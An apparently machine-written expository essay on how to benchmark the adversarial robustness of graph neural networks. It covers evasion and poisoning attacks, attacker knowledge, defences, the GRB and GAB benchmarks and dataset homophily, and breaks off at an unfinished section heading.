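# Benchmarking the adversarial robustness of graph neural networks: what a unified evaluation suite must standardise

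## What attacks on graph neural networks do, and what a benchmark of them is for

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, meaning a network of linked items such as people joined by friendships or papers joined by citations, and makes predictions about those items. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes some of the predictions wrong. Researchers have published many attacks and defences since 2018, but they tested them on different graphs and under different rules about what the attacker may do, so their results often cannot be compared. A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of graphs, models, attacks and scoring rules that makes the comparison possible.

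### How the model classifies a node

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of links between them. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describes it. In Cora, a citation network used in much of this research, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. The features record which words a paper contains, and each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. Node classification means predicting the class of every node from the features, the links and the known classes of a few nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and tested it on 1,000 others.

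That model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, works in layers, and each layer begins by mixing a node's features with those of its neighbours. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, write this step for node $i$ as

$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{d_i+1}\,h_i + \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\,h_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the node's current list of features, $d_i$ is its number of links, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise. When all the nodes involved have the same number of links, the formula gives the plain average of the node and its neighbours. Otherwise a neighbour with many links counts for less. The layer then multiplies the result by weights learned in training and sets negative values to zero. The next layer averages again, so after two layers a node's features depend on nodes up to two links away. A last step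 turns the final features into a probability for each class.

Most of the GCN's accuracy seems to come from the averaging. When Wu and colleagues removed the nonlinear steps between the rounds of averaging, the simplified model was about as accurate as the GCN on citation and social networks. Averaging helps because linked nodes in such graphs mostly share a class (researchers call these graphs homophilous), so the papers linked to an ambiguous paper provide evidence that its own words lack. Averaging also makes the model vulnerable, because an attacker who can add a link can add a term to the average.

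### One added link

Suppose each node has a single feature, a score, and the model puts a node in class A if its averaged score is above zero and in class B otherwise. The target node scores 1 and has two neighbours, which score 1 and −0.5. With a plain average the model computes

$$\frac{1 + 1 - 0.5}{3} = 0.5$$

and puts the target in class A. The attacker now adds one link, from the target to a node that scores −3:

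$$\frac{1 + 1 - 0.5 - 3}{4} = -0.375$$

The target moves to class B, although neither its own score nor the model has changed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes a realistic version, in which a fraudster hijacks some accounts and manipulates them to change the prediction for an account he does not control.

It was not obvious beforehand whether links would make a model more or less robust. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that a prediction based on many nodes might be steadier than one based on a single node, but that a single manipulation might also spread along the links. Averaging the scores can produce either effect. If the target has eight neighbours instead of two, and the nine scores again average 0.5, the link to the node scoring −3 lowers the average only to 0.15. The target stays in class A, and the attacker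 needs a second link of the same kind to change the prediction.

With the GCN's actual weights, the attack's success also depends on which node the attacker picks. In the small example, the target has three links after the attack. If each of its neighbours also has three links, every weight is 1/4 and the target's score is −0.375, as before. If the node scoring −3 instead has 35 links, its weight drops to 1/12, the target's score is 0.125, and the attack fails.

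### The attacker's problem

Write $G$ for the original graph, $G'$ for the graph after the attack, $f$ for the victim model (the model under attack), $y_v$ for the true class of node $v$, and $T$ for the nodes that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{G'} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G')_v \neq y_v\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(G, G') \le \Delta$$

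The bracketed term is 1 when the prediction for $v$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the sum counts wrong predictions. The set $T$ can be a single node or a whole test set. The distance $d$ counts the attacker's changes, and the budget $\Delta$ is the maximum number allowed. Zügner and colleagues count every link added or removed and every feature entry altered. Without a budget, the attacker could rewrite the whole graph, and we would learn nothing about the model from a successful attack. In the small example, a budget of 1 is enough.

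An evasion attack alters the graph after training, so $f$ stays fixed, whereas a poisoning attack alters it before training, so $f$ depends on $G'$ because the model learns from the altered graph.

The attack objective in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) counts a prediction as a success for the attacker if it differs from the model's prediction on the unchanged graph. Taken literally, this rewards the attacker for correcting nodes that the model had misclassified, so comparing predictions with the true classes is safer.

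No one solves this problem exactly on a graph of realistic size. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes where an attacker could add or remove a link, and there are about 6.7 trillion ways to change two of them. A link is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot adjust it in tiny steps like the brightness of a pixel. Attack algorithms therefore search approximately. Most look for the changes that increase the model's loss, a smooth measure of its error, by the largest amount. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, also states the problem this way. Because an approximate search can miss the best attack, a defence that withstands one in a test may still fail against a stronger attack.

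### Defences, and why surviving an attack proves little

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) sorts the defences into three families. Some clean the graph before the model uses it, for example by deleting links between nodes with dissimilar features. Others change the training, for example by including graphs that an attack has already altered. The rest change the architecture, for example by replacing the average with something closer to a median, which a single extreme neighbour moves much less. In the small example, the median of the four scores is 0.25, so the target would have stayed in class A.

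Now add a cleaning defence to the example: before averaging, it deletes every link between nodes whose scores differ by more than 3. The target scores 1 and the attacker's node −3, a difference of 4, so the defence deletes the new link and the target keeps its average of 0.5. A researcher who tried only this attack would report that the defence holds against one added link. But a link to a node scoring −2 gets through the filter, and the average becomes

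$$\frac{1 + 1 - 0.5 - 2}{4} = -0.125$$

which is class B. The defence was never robust at a budget of 1, and the researcher had simply tried the wrong link.

The same holds in general. The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy on the worst graph that the budget permits. Any particular attack produces one of the permitted graphs, and accuracy on that graph cannot be lower than accuracy on the worst one:

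$$\min_{G' :\, d(G,G') \le \Delta} \mathrm{acc}(f, G') \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}(f, G'_{\text{attack}})$$

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. A stronger attack brings the bound closer to the true value, while a weak one leaves it too high and makes the defence look better than it is. Because this error always overestimates robustness, Mujkanovic and colleagues put the burden of proof on the people who propose a defence. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter a prediction.

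Weak attackers are still worth testing because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note, a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. Results from a test with a less informed attacker apply to attackers of that kind, so a benchmark has to specify which kind it used.

### What a reader should be able to conclude

A benchmark's results should show which defence works, against which attackers, on which graphs, and how much accuracy it loses when there is no attack. Zheng and colleagues report all four for a citation network of 659,574 papers, where the attacker can add new nodes after training but has no access to the victim model. The undefended model, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It classified 68.02% of the test nodes correctly on the unchanged graph and 56.63% under the strongest attack, with a spread of 6.75 points over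 ten repetitions. The same model, trained with attacks included, scored 67.93% and 67.69% respectively. The defence therefore lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a point on the unchanged graph and raised it by about eleven points under attack.

The undefended model has to be in the table, because 67.69% means little until one knows that an ordinary model falls to 56.63%.

The conclusion depends on the attacker, the graph and which drawbacks are counted. The attackers in this test did not know the defence, so 67.69% is only an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who does. The ranking of models differed across the five graphs that Zheng and colleagues used, so a defence that leads on one citation network may not lead on a social network. A defence's drawbacks include the computation it needs as well as any accuracy it loses. Two of the defences tested, GNNGuard and GNN-SVD, compute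 on a full table of every node against every other. For the citation network above, that table would have about 435 billion entries, so neither defence can run on graphs of that size.

### From Nettack to GAB

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, an attack that alters a few links or features to change the prediction for one chosen node. They described their work as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gathered nine graph attacks and four graph defences into one code library, with the GCN as the only supported graph model. Such a library gives researchers common code, but each of them still chooses the graphs, the attack budget and the scoring.

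Zheng and colleagues built the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) to address three problems they saw in earlier work: most of it used very small graphs, it tested attacks and defences on only a few basic models, and its scenarios were ill-defined or unrealistic. Mujkanovic and colleagues (2022) attacked seven popular defences with attacks designed for each and found earlier robustness estimates about 40% too optimistic. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, May 2026) introduced GAB, which took 453,461 training runs, and found that attacks had still been published with inconsistent settings.

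The original evaluation of Nettack reported no standard deviations, and its training, validation and test splits of the nodes were not public. The evaluation code for FGA, another well-known attack, was never public. A third attack, PR-BCD, was introduced without a comparison to either of these, even on small graphs.

| Work | Attacks covered | Graphs | Models and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRB, by Zheng and colleagues | After training; whole test set | Five, from 2,680 to 659,574 nodes | Seven undefended models, five defences |
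| The 2022 study, by Mujkanovic and colleagues | Before and after training; single nodes and whole test set | Two small citation networks, plus one trial on a graph of about 170,000 nodes | One undefended model, seven defences |
| GAB, by Ngo and colleagues | Before and after training; single nodes | Six, from 2,277 to 169,343 nodes | Four undefended models, eight defences (nine by the count in the paper's body) |

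The three works answer different questions, so a newer one does not simply replace an older one. GAB adds what its designers found missing from GRB, namely attacks on chosen nodes, attacks before training, and heterophilous graphs, in which linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. Its largest graph, however, has about a quarter as many nodes as GRB's largest. Ngo and colleagues also assume that attacker and defender do not know each other's methods. They include one attack in a version fitted to the defended model, but exclude attacks built to defeat a particular defence as outside their scope. They also leave out certificates, because most of the defences they tested do not provide them. A low misclassification rate in GAB (the share of attacked nodes, all classified correctly beforehand, that the victim model gets wrong afterwards) is therefore evidence about an attacker who does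 not know the defence, and does not contradict the 2022 study, whose attackers knew everything about the model they were attacking.

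## Specifying the attacker: poisoning, evasion, access and permitted changes

Two benchmarks can give very different robustness results for the same defence on the same graph because one attacker acts before training and the other after it, or because one knows more or can change more. A benchmark designer has to settle these points before choosing an attack algorithm.

### Evasion and poisoning as formulas

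Let $\theta$ be the weights that the model learns, $\Phi(G)$ the set of graphs that the budget permits, $L_{\text{train}}$ the loss that training minimises and $L_{\text{atk}}$ the loss that the attacker tries to raise. An evasion attack solves

$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G)\big)$$

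and a poisoning attack solves

$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

The poisoning and evasion formulas differ only in the graph used for training. In poisoning, each candidate graph $G'$ produces its own weights, so the attacker would have to train a model to evaluate each candidate.

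Poisoning can change a model's predictions by moving the threshold it learns. In the previous section's example, the model put a node in class A if its averaged score was above zero. Suppose training instead sets this threshold halfway between the averaged scores of two labelled nodes, one from each class. The labelled class A node scores 1 and has one neighbour, which also scores 1, so its average is 1. The labelled class B node averages −1. The threshold is therefore 0, and a target that averages 0.2 falls in class A. Before training, the attacker links the labelled class A node to a node that scores 4. The labelled node's average rises to 2, the threshold moves to 0.5, and the target falls in class B, although the attacker changed neither the target nor its neighbours. After training, the same link would not affect the target, because the threshold would stay at 0.

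### Two ways to poison

It takes less computation to run an evasion attack on a trained model and then train the victim on the altered graph. The attacker hopes that the changes will also mislead the newly trained model. When Mujkanovic and colleagues used this method against ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up graph together with the model, the changes worked only if the victim trained with the same random seed. They solved the problem by preparing several models with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the attack.

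The other way is to differentiate through training. Training is a series of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(G')\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step depends on the graph, so the final weights do too, and the chain rule gives the effect of every possible link on the attacker's loss after training. Researchers call the result a meta-gradient. In the small example, let the new link have a strength $w$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The labelled node then averages $(2+4w)/(2+w)$, and at $w=0$ the threshold rises by 0.75 per unit of $w$. An attacker who follows this slope finds the link. For an evasion attack the threshold is fixed and the slope is exactly zero, so an attacker who reuses evasion links would never pick this one.

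Metattack, published in 2019, changes one link at a time, always the one with the most promising meta-gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced Meta-PGD, which treats all links as numbers between 0 and 1, adjusts them together, and scales them back to the budget after each step. It then samples several discrete graphs from these numbers and keeps the most damaging one. They found that meta-gradient attacks almost always beat reusing link changes from evasion attacks, and that Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack.

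GAB uses the approach that needs less computation. Each attack produces one altered graph per target node. Ngo and colleagues score the already trained victim model on that graph for the evasion result, then retrain the victim on the same graph for the poisoning result. None of their seven attacks differentiates through training, so their poisoning figures may understate what a determined poisoner could do.

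### Attacking before and after training

Nothing stops an attacker from doing both. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, called the combination a symbiotic attack:

$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G^*)\big), \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big), \quad G^* = \arg\max_{\tilde G \in \Phi(\hat G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde G)\big)$$

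The attacker poisons the graph into $\hat G$, the victim trains on it, and the attacker then alters it again into $G^*$. In the sequential version, the poisoning step ignores the later evasion attack. In the joint version, the attacker runs a trial evasion attack inside every poisoning step to look for weights that will be vulnerable to evasion.

The combined attack, with a total budget of 5% of the links split evenly between the two stages, cut a GCN's accuracy on the citation network PubMed from 78% to 3%. Evasion alone cut it to 41% and poisoning alone to 12%. The combined attack beat poisoning in every test but did not always beat evasion. On Cora, evasion reduced a graph attention network's accuracy to 22%, while the combined attack reduced it only to 29%. An attacker free to divide the budget could have spent all of it on evasion, so the combined attack's weaker result must come from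 the even split or from an imperfect search. A benchmark that includes this attacker should let the attacker choose the split.

### What the attacker knows

Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge with one word, but its meaning varies between papers. GRB's "black-box" attacker sees the whole graph, the features and every label except those of the test nodes, and may query the victim a limited number of times (the scenario's definition doesn't specify the limit). In GAB, a black-box attacker has neither the model's parameters nor the labels. A "grey-box" attacker, which Ngo and colleagues chose, has the training data and labels and can train a surrogate on them. GRB's black-box attacker is therefore roughly GAB's grey-box attacker with queries added.

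Other papers use "black-box" still more loosely. In *PEANUT* (2026), an evasion attack, the "restricted black-box" attacker has no training data but reads the model's output scores. *Devil's Hand* (2025) concerns systems that train on graph data users have scrambled for privacy, and its attacker knows nothing about the model or even the target node. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, call their attacker black-box although it has the original graph, some labels and a surrogate model.

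| Work | Label | What the label means there |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (GRB) | Black-box | Has the graph, training labels and limited queries; does not know the model or defence |
| Ngo and colleagues (GAB) | Black-box | Has neither the model's parameters nor labels |
| Ngo and colleagues (GAB) | Grey-box | Has the training data and labels; trains a surrogate |
| *PEANUT* | Restricted black-box | Sees output scores; has no parameters, gradients or training data |
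| *Devil's Hand* | Practical black-box | Knows nothing about the model or the target node; adds fake users |
| Choi and colleagues | Black-box | Has the graph, some labels and a surrogate |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | White-box | Knows the data, the parameters and the defence |

The description "trains a surrogate" doesn't specify whether the surrogate shares the victim's architecture. In GAB, PR-BCD always uses a GCN as its surrogate. When the victim was also a GCN, PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 tests on homophilous graphs. Against the other undefended models, it did not beat even FGA under evasion. An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly is stronger, so a benchmark should report results for matched and unmatched surrogate-victim architectures separately.

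The benchmark should also specify whether the attacker knows the labels of the target nodes. The attacker's loss compares predictions with the true classes, which a real attacker may not know for those nodes. GRB withholds these labels. In fraud detection, however, a fraudster knows that his own accounts are fraudulent, so withholding the labels would make the attacker too weak.

Zheng and colleagues also concede that a defence cannot rely on secrecy. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They respond by testing each defence against many attacks, none designed for it. This measures general resistance, but measuring the worst case still requires a white-box test.

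### The defender who remembers the clean graph

In a transductive test the nodes that will later be scored are already in the graph during training, without their labels. If the attack comes after training, the defender has seen the clean version of everything the attacker will alter. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that this makes the problem trivial. Take any trained model, store the clean graph next to it, and at prediction time throw away whatever graph arrives and use the stored one:

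$$\tilde f_\theta(G') = f_\theta(G) \quad \text{for every } G' \in \Phi(G)$$

The predictions never change, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy at any budget. If the underlying model has the lowest possible clean error, this trick also minimises the worst error the attacker can cause, which is the goal of adversarial training. It is useless in practice because it also ignores genuine changes to the graph.

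No one would submit such a defence openly, but a model can learn something close to it. Gosch and colleagues re-examined an earlier method that combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model guesses the classes of all unlabelled nodes, including test nodes, and a second model trains on the guesses. The guesses are made on the clean graph, so they give the second model clean information about the test nodes. Most of the reported robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training without it could even lower robust accuracy. They then applied the same method to a more flexible model, GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under very large attacks because it had learned to ignore the links and remember which guess belonged to which node's features.

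The 2020 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, had the same flaw in another form. Competitors attacked a large academic graph by adding nodes, and the test nodes were available during training. Zheng and colleagues point out that a defender could memorise the legitimate nodes and treat every unfamiliar one as an attack. GRB therefore keeps validation and test nodes out of the training graph. *EvA* (2025), which presents an evolutionary-search attack, also uses the inductive setting for its main experiments. It gives transductive results only as a supplement and warns that they can give a false sense of robustness.

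GAB is transductive, so its evasion half has this loophole. A defence that stored the clean graph would have a misclassification rate of 0% there, because it classified every target node correctly before the attack. The trick fails in the poisoning half, where the retrained model sees only the altered graph, so a transductive benchmark that reports only evasion has no protection against it.

### When real attackers act, and what they can change

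Zheng and colleagues chose evasion because they think the usual target is a model that its owner has trained and deployed in secret. They chose the inductive setting because such a model trains on trusted data and then classifies new nodes, such as new users. Ngo and colleagues, whose benchmark covers poisoning and attacks on chosen nodes, argue that targeted attacks are often harder to detect in real systems. Erdogan and colleagues argue that poisoning should be taken seriously because many graphs are public or come from social media, where outsiders can alter the data before anyone trains on it.

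These arguments apply to different stages of the same system. If a platform retrains its fraud detector every month on its own records, fake accounts that appear in the second week are an evasion attack on the current model. Any that remain at the end of the month become part of the next model's training data. GRB's assumption of trusted training data holds only if somebody cleans the records before retraining.

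The two benchmarks also permit different changes. In a modification attack the attacker adds or removes links between existing nodes, or edits their features. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that this takes permission over parts of the graph that already exist, and can easily set off alarms. In an injection attack the original graph stays as it is. Choi and colleagues define it precisely. If $V$ is the set of original nodes and $V_{\text{in}}$ the set of new ones, the new links must satisfy

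$$E_{\text{in}} \subset (V' \times V') \setminus (V \times V), \quad V' = V \cup V_{\text{in}}$$

so every new link has at least one new node at its end, and separate budgets limit the number of new nodes and new links.

Three recent papers describe what an attacker could do in a specific application. Choi and colleagues model gangs that post reviews under several identities, spread false news through several accounts, or work with doctors and insurance agents to obtain fake diagnoses. The gang adds nodes so that the detector will classify its existing fraud nodes as honest. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) models an intruder who controls some machines in a computer network but does not know the classifier, its features or how it builds the graph. The intruder can open legitimate or malicious connections from a compromised machine to others,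 or add new machines. In *Devil's Hand* the attacker registers fake users, links them to the target and to each other, and chooses all the data they report.

These are simulations, some using data from real platforms, and none documents criminals attacking a deployed graph neural network. They still help show which changes are plausible, because each starts from what a person could do in the system and works out the effect on the graph. All three allow only additions, and none lets the attacker delete a stranger's link or connect two strangers, which is routine in modification attacks. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* makes the general point that real adversaries may not be able to rewrite arbitrary links.

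GRB's definition of injection also gives the attacker a lot of freedom. New nodes may link to any existing node, which suits a citation network, where a fake paper can cite any other paper, but not a social network where the other person has to accept the connection. GRB limits each feature of a new node only to a range. The features in its Cora graph are derived from text, and arbitrary values within that range may not match any text a person could write. A designer who wants a realistic attacker should first list the actions permitted in the system, then derive the permitted graph changes from them.

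### Whether the changes must go unnoticed

The first attacks on graphs borrowed a condition from image research, where an altered picture should look the same to a person. People cannot judge this by eye for a graph with thousands of nodes, so researchers substituted statistical tests. Zügner and colleagues compared degree distributions, or how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. They fitted a power law, $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, to the clean and attacked graphs, once with a shared $\alpha$ and once with separate ones, and allowed the attack only if the separate fits were hardly any better. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) instead proposes that the attack preserve the distribution of homophily, meaning how similar nodes are to their neighbours.

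Zheng and colleagues think that tests comparing the altered graph with the original make little sense for poisoning. A defender who has the original graph would train on it, and one who does not has nothing to compare the altered graph with. Even a defender who noticed a shift in the degree distribution would not know which links caused it. They argue that noticeability should be judged from the defender's side, and GRB sets only simple limits on the number of changes and the range of features.

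Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined four noticeability tests on Cora. For each attack, they generated four times as many candidate links as the budget allowed and chose those that affected the test least. The noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect. Scores on all four tests also stayed near zero until the attacker had changed between 5% and 12% of the links, and none of the tests reached statistical significance below 10%. Adding one of these tests to a benchmark as a constraint would hardly restrain a competent attacker.

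Jo and colleagues instead propose training a detector to score how likely each link is to belong to the original graph. They define the noticeability of an attack as the probability that a randomly chosen original link scores higher than a randomly chosen attack link. A value of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance. The detector was the best of twelve methods in 23 of 28 comparisons. A benchmark operator can compute this probability because they know which links are attacks, and can retrain the detector as attacks change. The benchmark should report it alongside the success rate rather than set a hard threshold, which would tie the benchmark to one detector.

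An attack may also change a node so much that it no longer deserves its old class. If an attacker replaces most of a paper's citations, the model may be right to change its answer. Gosch and colleagues found that with a shared budget, most of the successfully attacked nodes had received more changes than they had links, even at moderate budgets. They therefore limited the changes to each node to half its number of links, rounded down. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, an undefended GCN kept 48.5% accuracy under the larger of their two budgets with this limit and 38.0% without it. A drawback of this limit is that it is zero for a node with one link, so an attacker cannot change that node's links at all.

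### The fields to write down

The table lists what a benchmark must state for others to reproduce its attacker, and gives the entries for GRB's injection scenario and GAB.

| Field | GRB, injection scenario | GAB |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | After training, and before it |
| Test nodes during training | Absent | Present, without labels |
| What the defender trains on | Trusted graph | Clean graph (evasion) or altered graph (poisoning) |
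| Goal | Lower accuracy over the test set | Misclassify 50 chosen nodes, one at a time |
| Data the attacker sees | Whole graph; all labels except test labels | Training data and labels |
| Access to the victim | Limited queries | None; one fixed surrogate per attack |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | None |
| Permitted changes | New nodes with their own links and features | Adding or removing links; features in a side experiment |
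| Limits | Number of new nodes, links per new node, feature range | One to five changes per target |
| Retraining | None | On the altered graph, with settings chosen on the clean one |

GAB's last entry is a small inconsistency, because a defender whose data had been poisoned would have no clean graph on which to choose the model's settings. This can hardly matter with one to five changed links, but it could with a budget of 5% of all links.

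### Can one setting stand for the other?

Evasion tests need much less computation than poisoning tests because the victim trains only once, so it would be convenient if their results also held for poisoning. GAB and the symbiotic study both compared the two. The GAB rows below give misclassification rates after one change, so higher figures mean a stronger attack. The rows from the symbiotic study give the accuracy left after changes to 5% of the links, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

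| Source and measure | Attack and victim | Graph | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues, misclassified | Nettack, average of four undefended models | Cora | 26.65% | 32.56% |
| | | CiteSeer | 26.06% | 34.79% |
| | | PubMed | 31.03% | 30.09% |
| | FGA, undefended GCN | Squirrel | 62.40% | 63.87% |
| | FGA, RUNG | Squirrel | 1.87% | 20.53% |
| | FGA, RUNG | Chameleon | 0.93% | 16.40% |
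| | SGA, undefended GCN | ogbn-arxiv | 36.67% | 36.67% |
| Erdogan and colleagues, accuracy left | PR-BCD, undefended GCN | PubMed | 41% | 12% |
| | | Cora | 41% | 46% |
| | | Cora, inductive | 42% | 68% |

For undefended models and one changed link, the gap between evasion and poisoning is modest. Nettack's average over the three homophilous graphs rises from 27.76% under evasion to 32.48% under poisoning, although its result on PubMed falls slightly. Ngo and colleagues call this a 4.72% relative increase, but the increase is 4.72 percentage points, or about 17% in relative terms. On ogbn-arxiv, the largest graph, nothing changes, probably because one link among more than a million barely affects training.

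The gap between evasion and poisoning can be very large for a defended model. On Squirrel, RUNG, which uses a robust form of averaging, gets almost no target nodes wrong when FGA attacks after training, but about a fifth wrong when it retrains on the same altered graph. Some of that rise may be chance, because the target nodes are ones the original model got right, and a retrained model can get a few of them wrong even on an unchanged graph. GAB's published procedure has no control run to measure this. GOttack, the weakest attack, left RUNG wrong on 6.27% of the nodes after retraining, so chance can explain at most about six of FGA's twenty percentage points. A benchmark that scores poisoning should also retrain every victim on the clean graph and report its error rate on the target nodes.

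Which attack looks strongest also depends on when the attack happens. GAB's simple baseline L¹D-RND picks links by node degree and features, without using gradients. On Chameleon, against undefended models, it was the best attack in 7 of 15 tests under evasion and 2 of 15 under poisoning, while FGA was best in 4 under evasion and 10 under poisoning.

According to GAB's summary, defences cope better with poisoning than with evasion. It cites Nettack, whose average success against defended models was 32.2% under evasion and 23.56% under poisoning. GAB's more detailed results point the other way. With one change allowed, and averaged over all seven attacks, poisoning did more damage than evasion to nearly every defence on nearly every graph. In the three exceptions, all on PubMed, the difference was one point or less. Both findings can hold only if the order reverses for larger budgets or for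 Nettack in particular, and I would not rely on the summary.

Results from Erdogan and colleagues show that no fixed correction could convert a poisoning result into an evasion result, or the reverse. On PubMed, where only 60 of 19,717 nodes have labels, poisoning does far more damage than evasion, which they attribute to the attacker's ability to disrupt the flow of information from those few labels during training. On Cora the two attacks do similar damage. When the test nodes join Cora only after training, evasion is as strong as before, but poisoning loses most of its effect because the attacker can no longer attach links to the test nodes and can change predictions only through the learned weights. Much of the damage attributed to poisoning in a transductive test therefore comes from altered links that are still in place when the model makes its predictions.

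An evasion result gives little evidence about robustness to poisoning, and vice versa. A benchmark for models that train once on vetted data and then classify new data can reasonably use inductive evasion alone. A benchmark for systems that retrain on data outsiders can modify needs both tests. If there is money for only one test on a fixed graph, poisoning is the safer choice, because a defence cannot pass it by memorising the clean graph.

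## Choosing graphs, target nodes and budgets

After specifying the attacker, benchmark designers must still choose the graphs, the nodes to attack and the number of changes allowed. Each choice can make the same attack look strong or weak, and the choice of graph can reverse the ranking of attacks.

### The graphs in GRB and GAB

| Benchmark | Graph | Nodes | Links | Links per node | Classes | Type |
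|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRB | Cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 1.9 | 7 | Citations |
| GRB | CiteSeer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 1.3 | 6 | Citations |
| GRB | Flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 5.0 | 7 | Online images |
| GRB | Reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 49.8 | 41 | Online posts |
| GRB | AMiner | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 4.4 | 18 | Citations |
| GAB | Cora | 2,708 | 5,069 | 1.9 | 7 | Citations, homophilous |
| GAB | CiteSeer | 3,327 | 3,668 | 1.1 | 6 | Citations, homophilous |
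| GAB | PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 2.2 | 3 | Citations, homophilous |
| GAB | Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 15.9 | 5 | Wikipedia pages, heterophilous |
| GAB | Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 41.7 | 5 | Wikipedia pages, heterophilous |
| GAB | ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 6.9 | 40 | Citations, large |

A node's degree is the number of links it has. Every link has two ends, so the average degree is twice the number of links per node.

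Cora and CiteSeer are small enough to run slow attacks on, and they allow comparison with older papers. PubMed has seven times as many nodes as Cora but is another sparse citation network. Flickr and Reddit add other kinds of data, and Reddit is the densest graph in either benchmark, with an average degree of about 100 against less than 4 on Cora. AMiner and ogbn-arxiv show whether a method can run on a larger graph. Chameleon and Squirrel are GAB's only heterophilous graphs.

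GAB uses different versions of Cora and CiteSeer from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues chose cleaned versions without duplicate papers, which have 28 and 136 fewer nodes than GAB's. These versions also replace the original word lists with numbers derived from the papers' text. GAB's dataset table may mix two versions. Its link counts for Cora and CiteSeer, 5,069 and 3,668, match those that Mujkanovic and colleagues give for smaller versions with 2,485 and 2,110 nodes. A benchmark should therefore publish its graph files, because the name "Cora" can refer to several different graphs.

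Two or three small citation graphs are too few, because results differ even among them. GNNGuard, which gives little or no weight to links between dissimilar nodes, was the most robust defence on GAB's homophilous graphs. The attack that most often did the most damage to it was SGA on Cora (6 of 10 tests), Nettack on CiteSeer (9 of 10) and PR-BCD on PubMed (8 of 10). The ranking of defences also varies. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the node features, held up well on CiteSeer but less well on Cora. They note that researchers developed most defences on these two graphs alone. Ngo and colleagues know of no other area of machine learning in which most results are based on so few datasets.

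Small citation graphs also contain few nodes with many links. Most nodes in Cora have two to five neighbours, so the results of an attack developed on it are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a social network where the typical user has a hundred.

### Measuring homophily

The simplest measure, edge homophily, is the share of links that join two nodes of the same class. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured 0.80 on their version of Cora and 0.74 on CiteSeer. Edge homophily is hard to compare across graphs because it depends on the number of classes. Links placed at random would join nodes of the same class half the time with two equally large classes, and a fifth of the time with five.

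Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, therefore use adjusted homophily, which subtracts the share expected by chance:

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - \sum_k p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

Here $h$ is the edge homophily and $p_k$ is the share of link ends that belong to nodes of class $k$. A value of 0 means that same-class links are only as common as expected by chance. If half the links join nodes of the same class, the adjusted value is 0 with two equal classes and 0.375 with five equal classes.

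Designers should calculate the share of links that join different classes in their own graphs instead of copying a label such as "heterophilous". *Curvature-Guided Sheaf Diffusion for Unsupervised Community Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (2026) lists Cora as heterophilous and gives this share as 83%, but the true figure is about 20%.

### How heterophily changes the ranking of attacks

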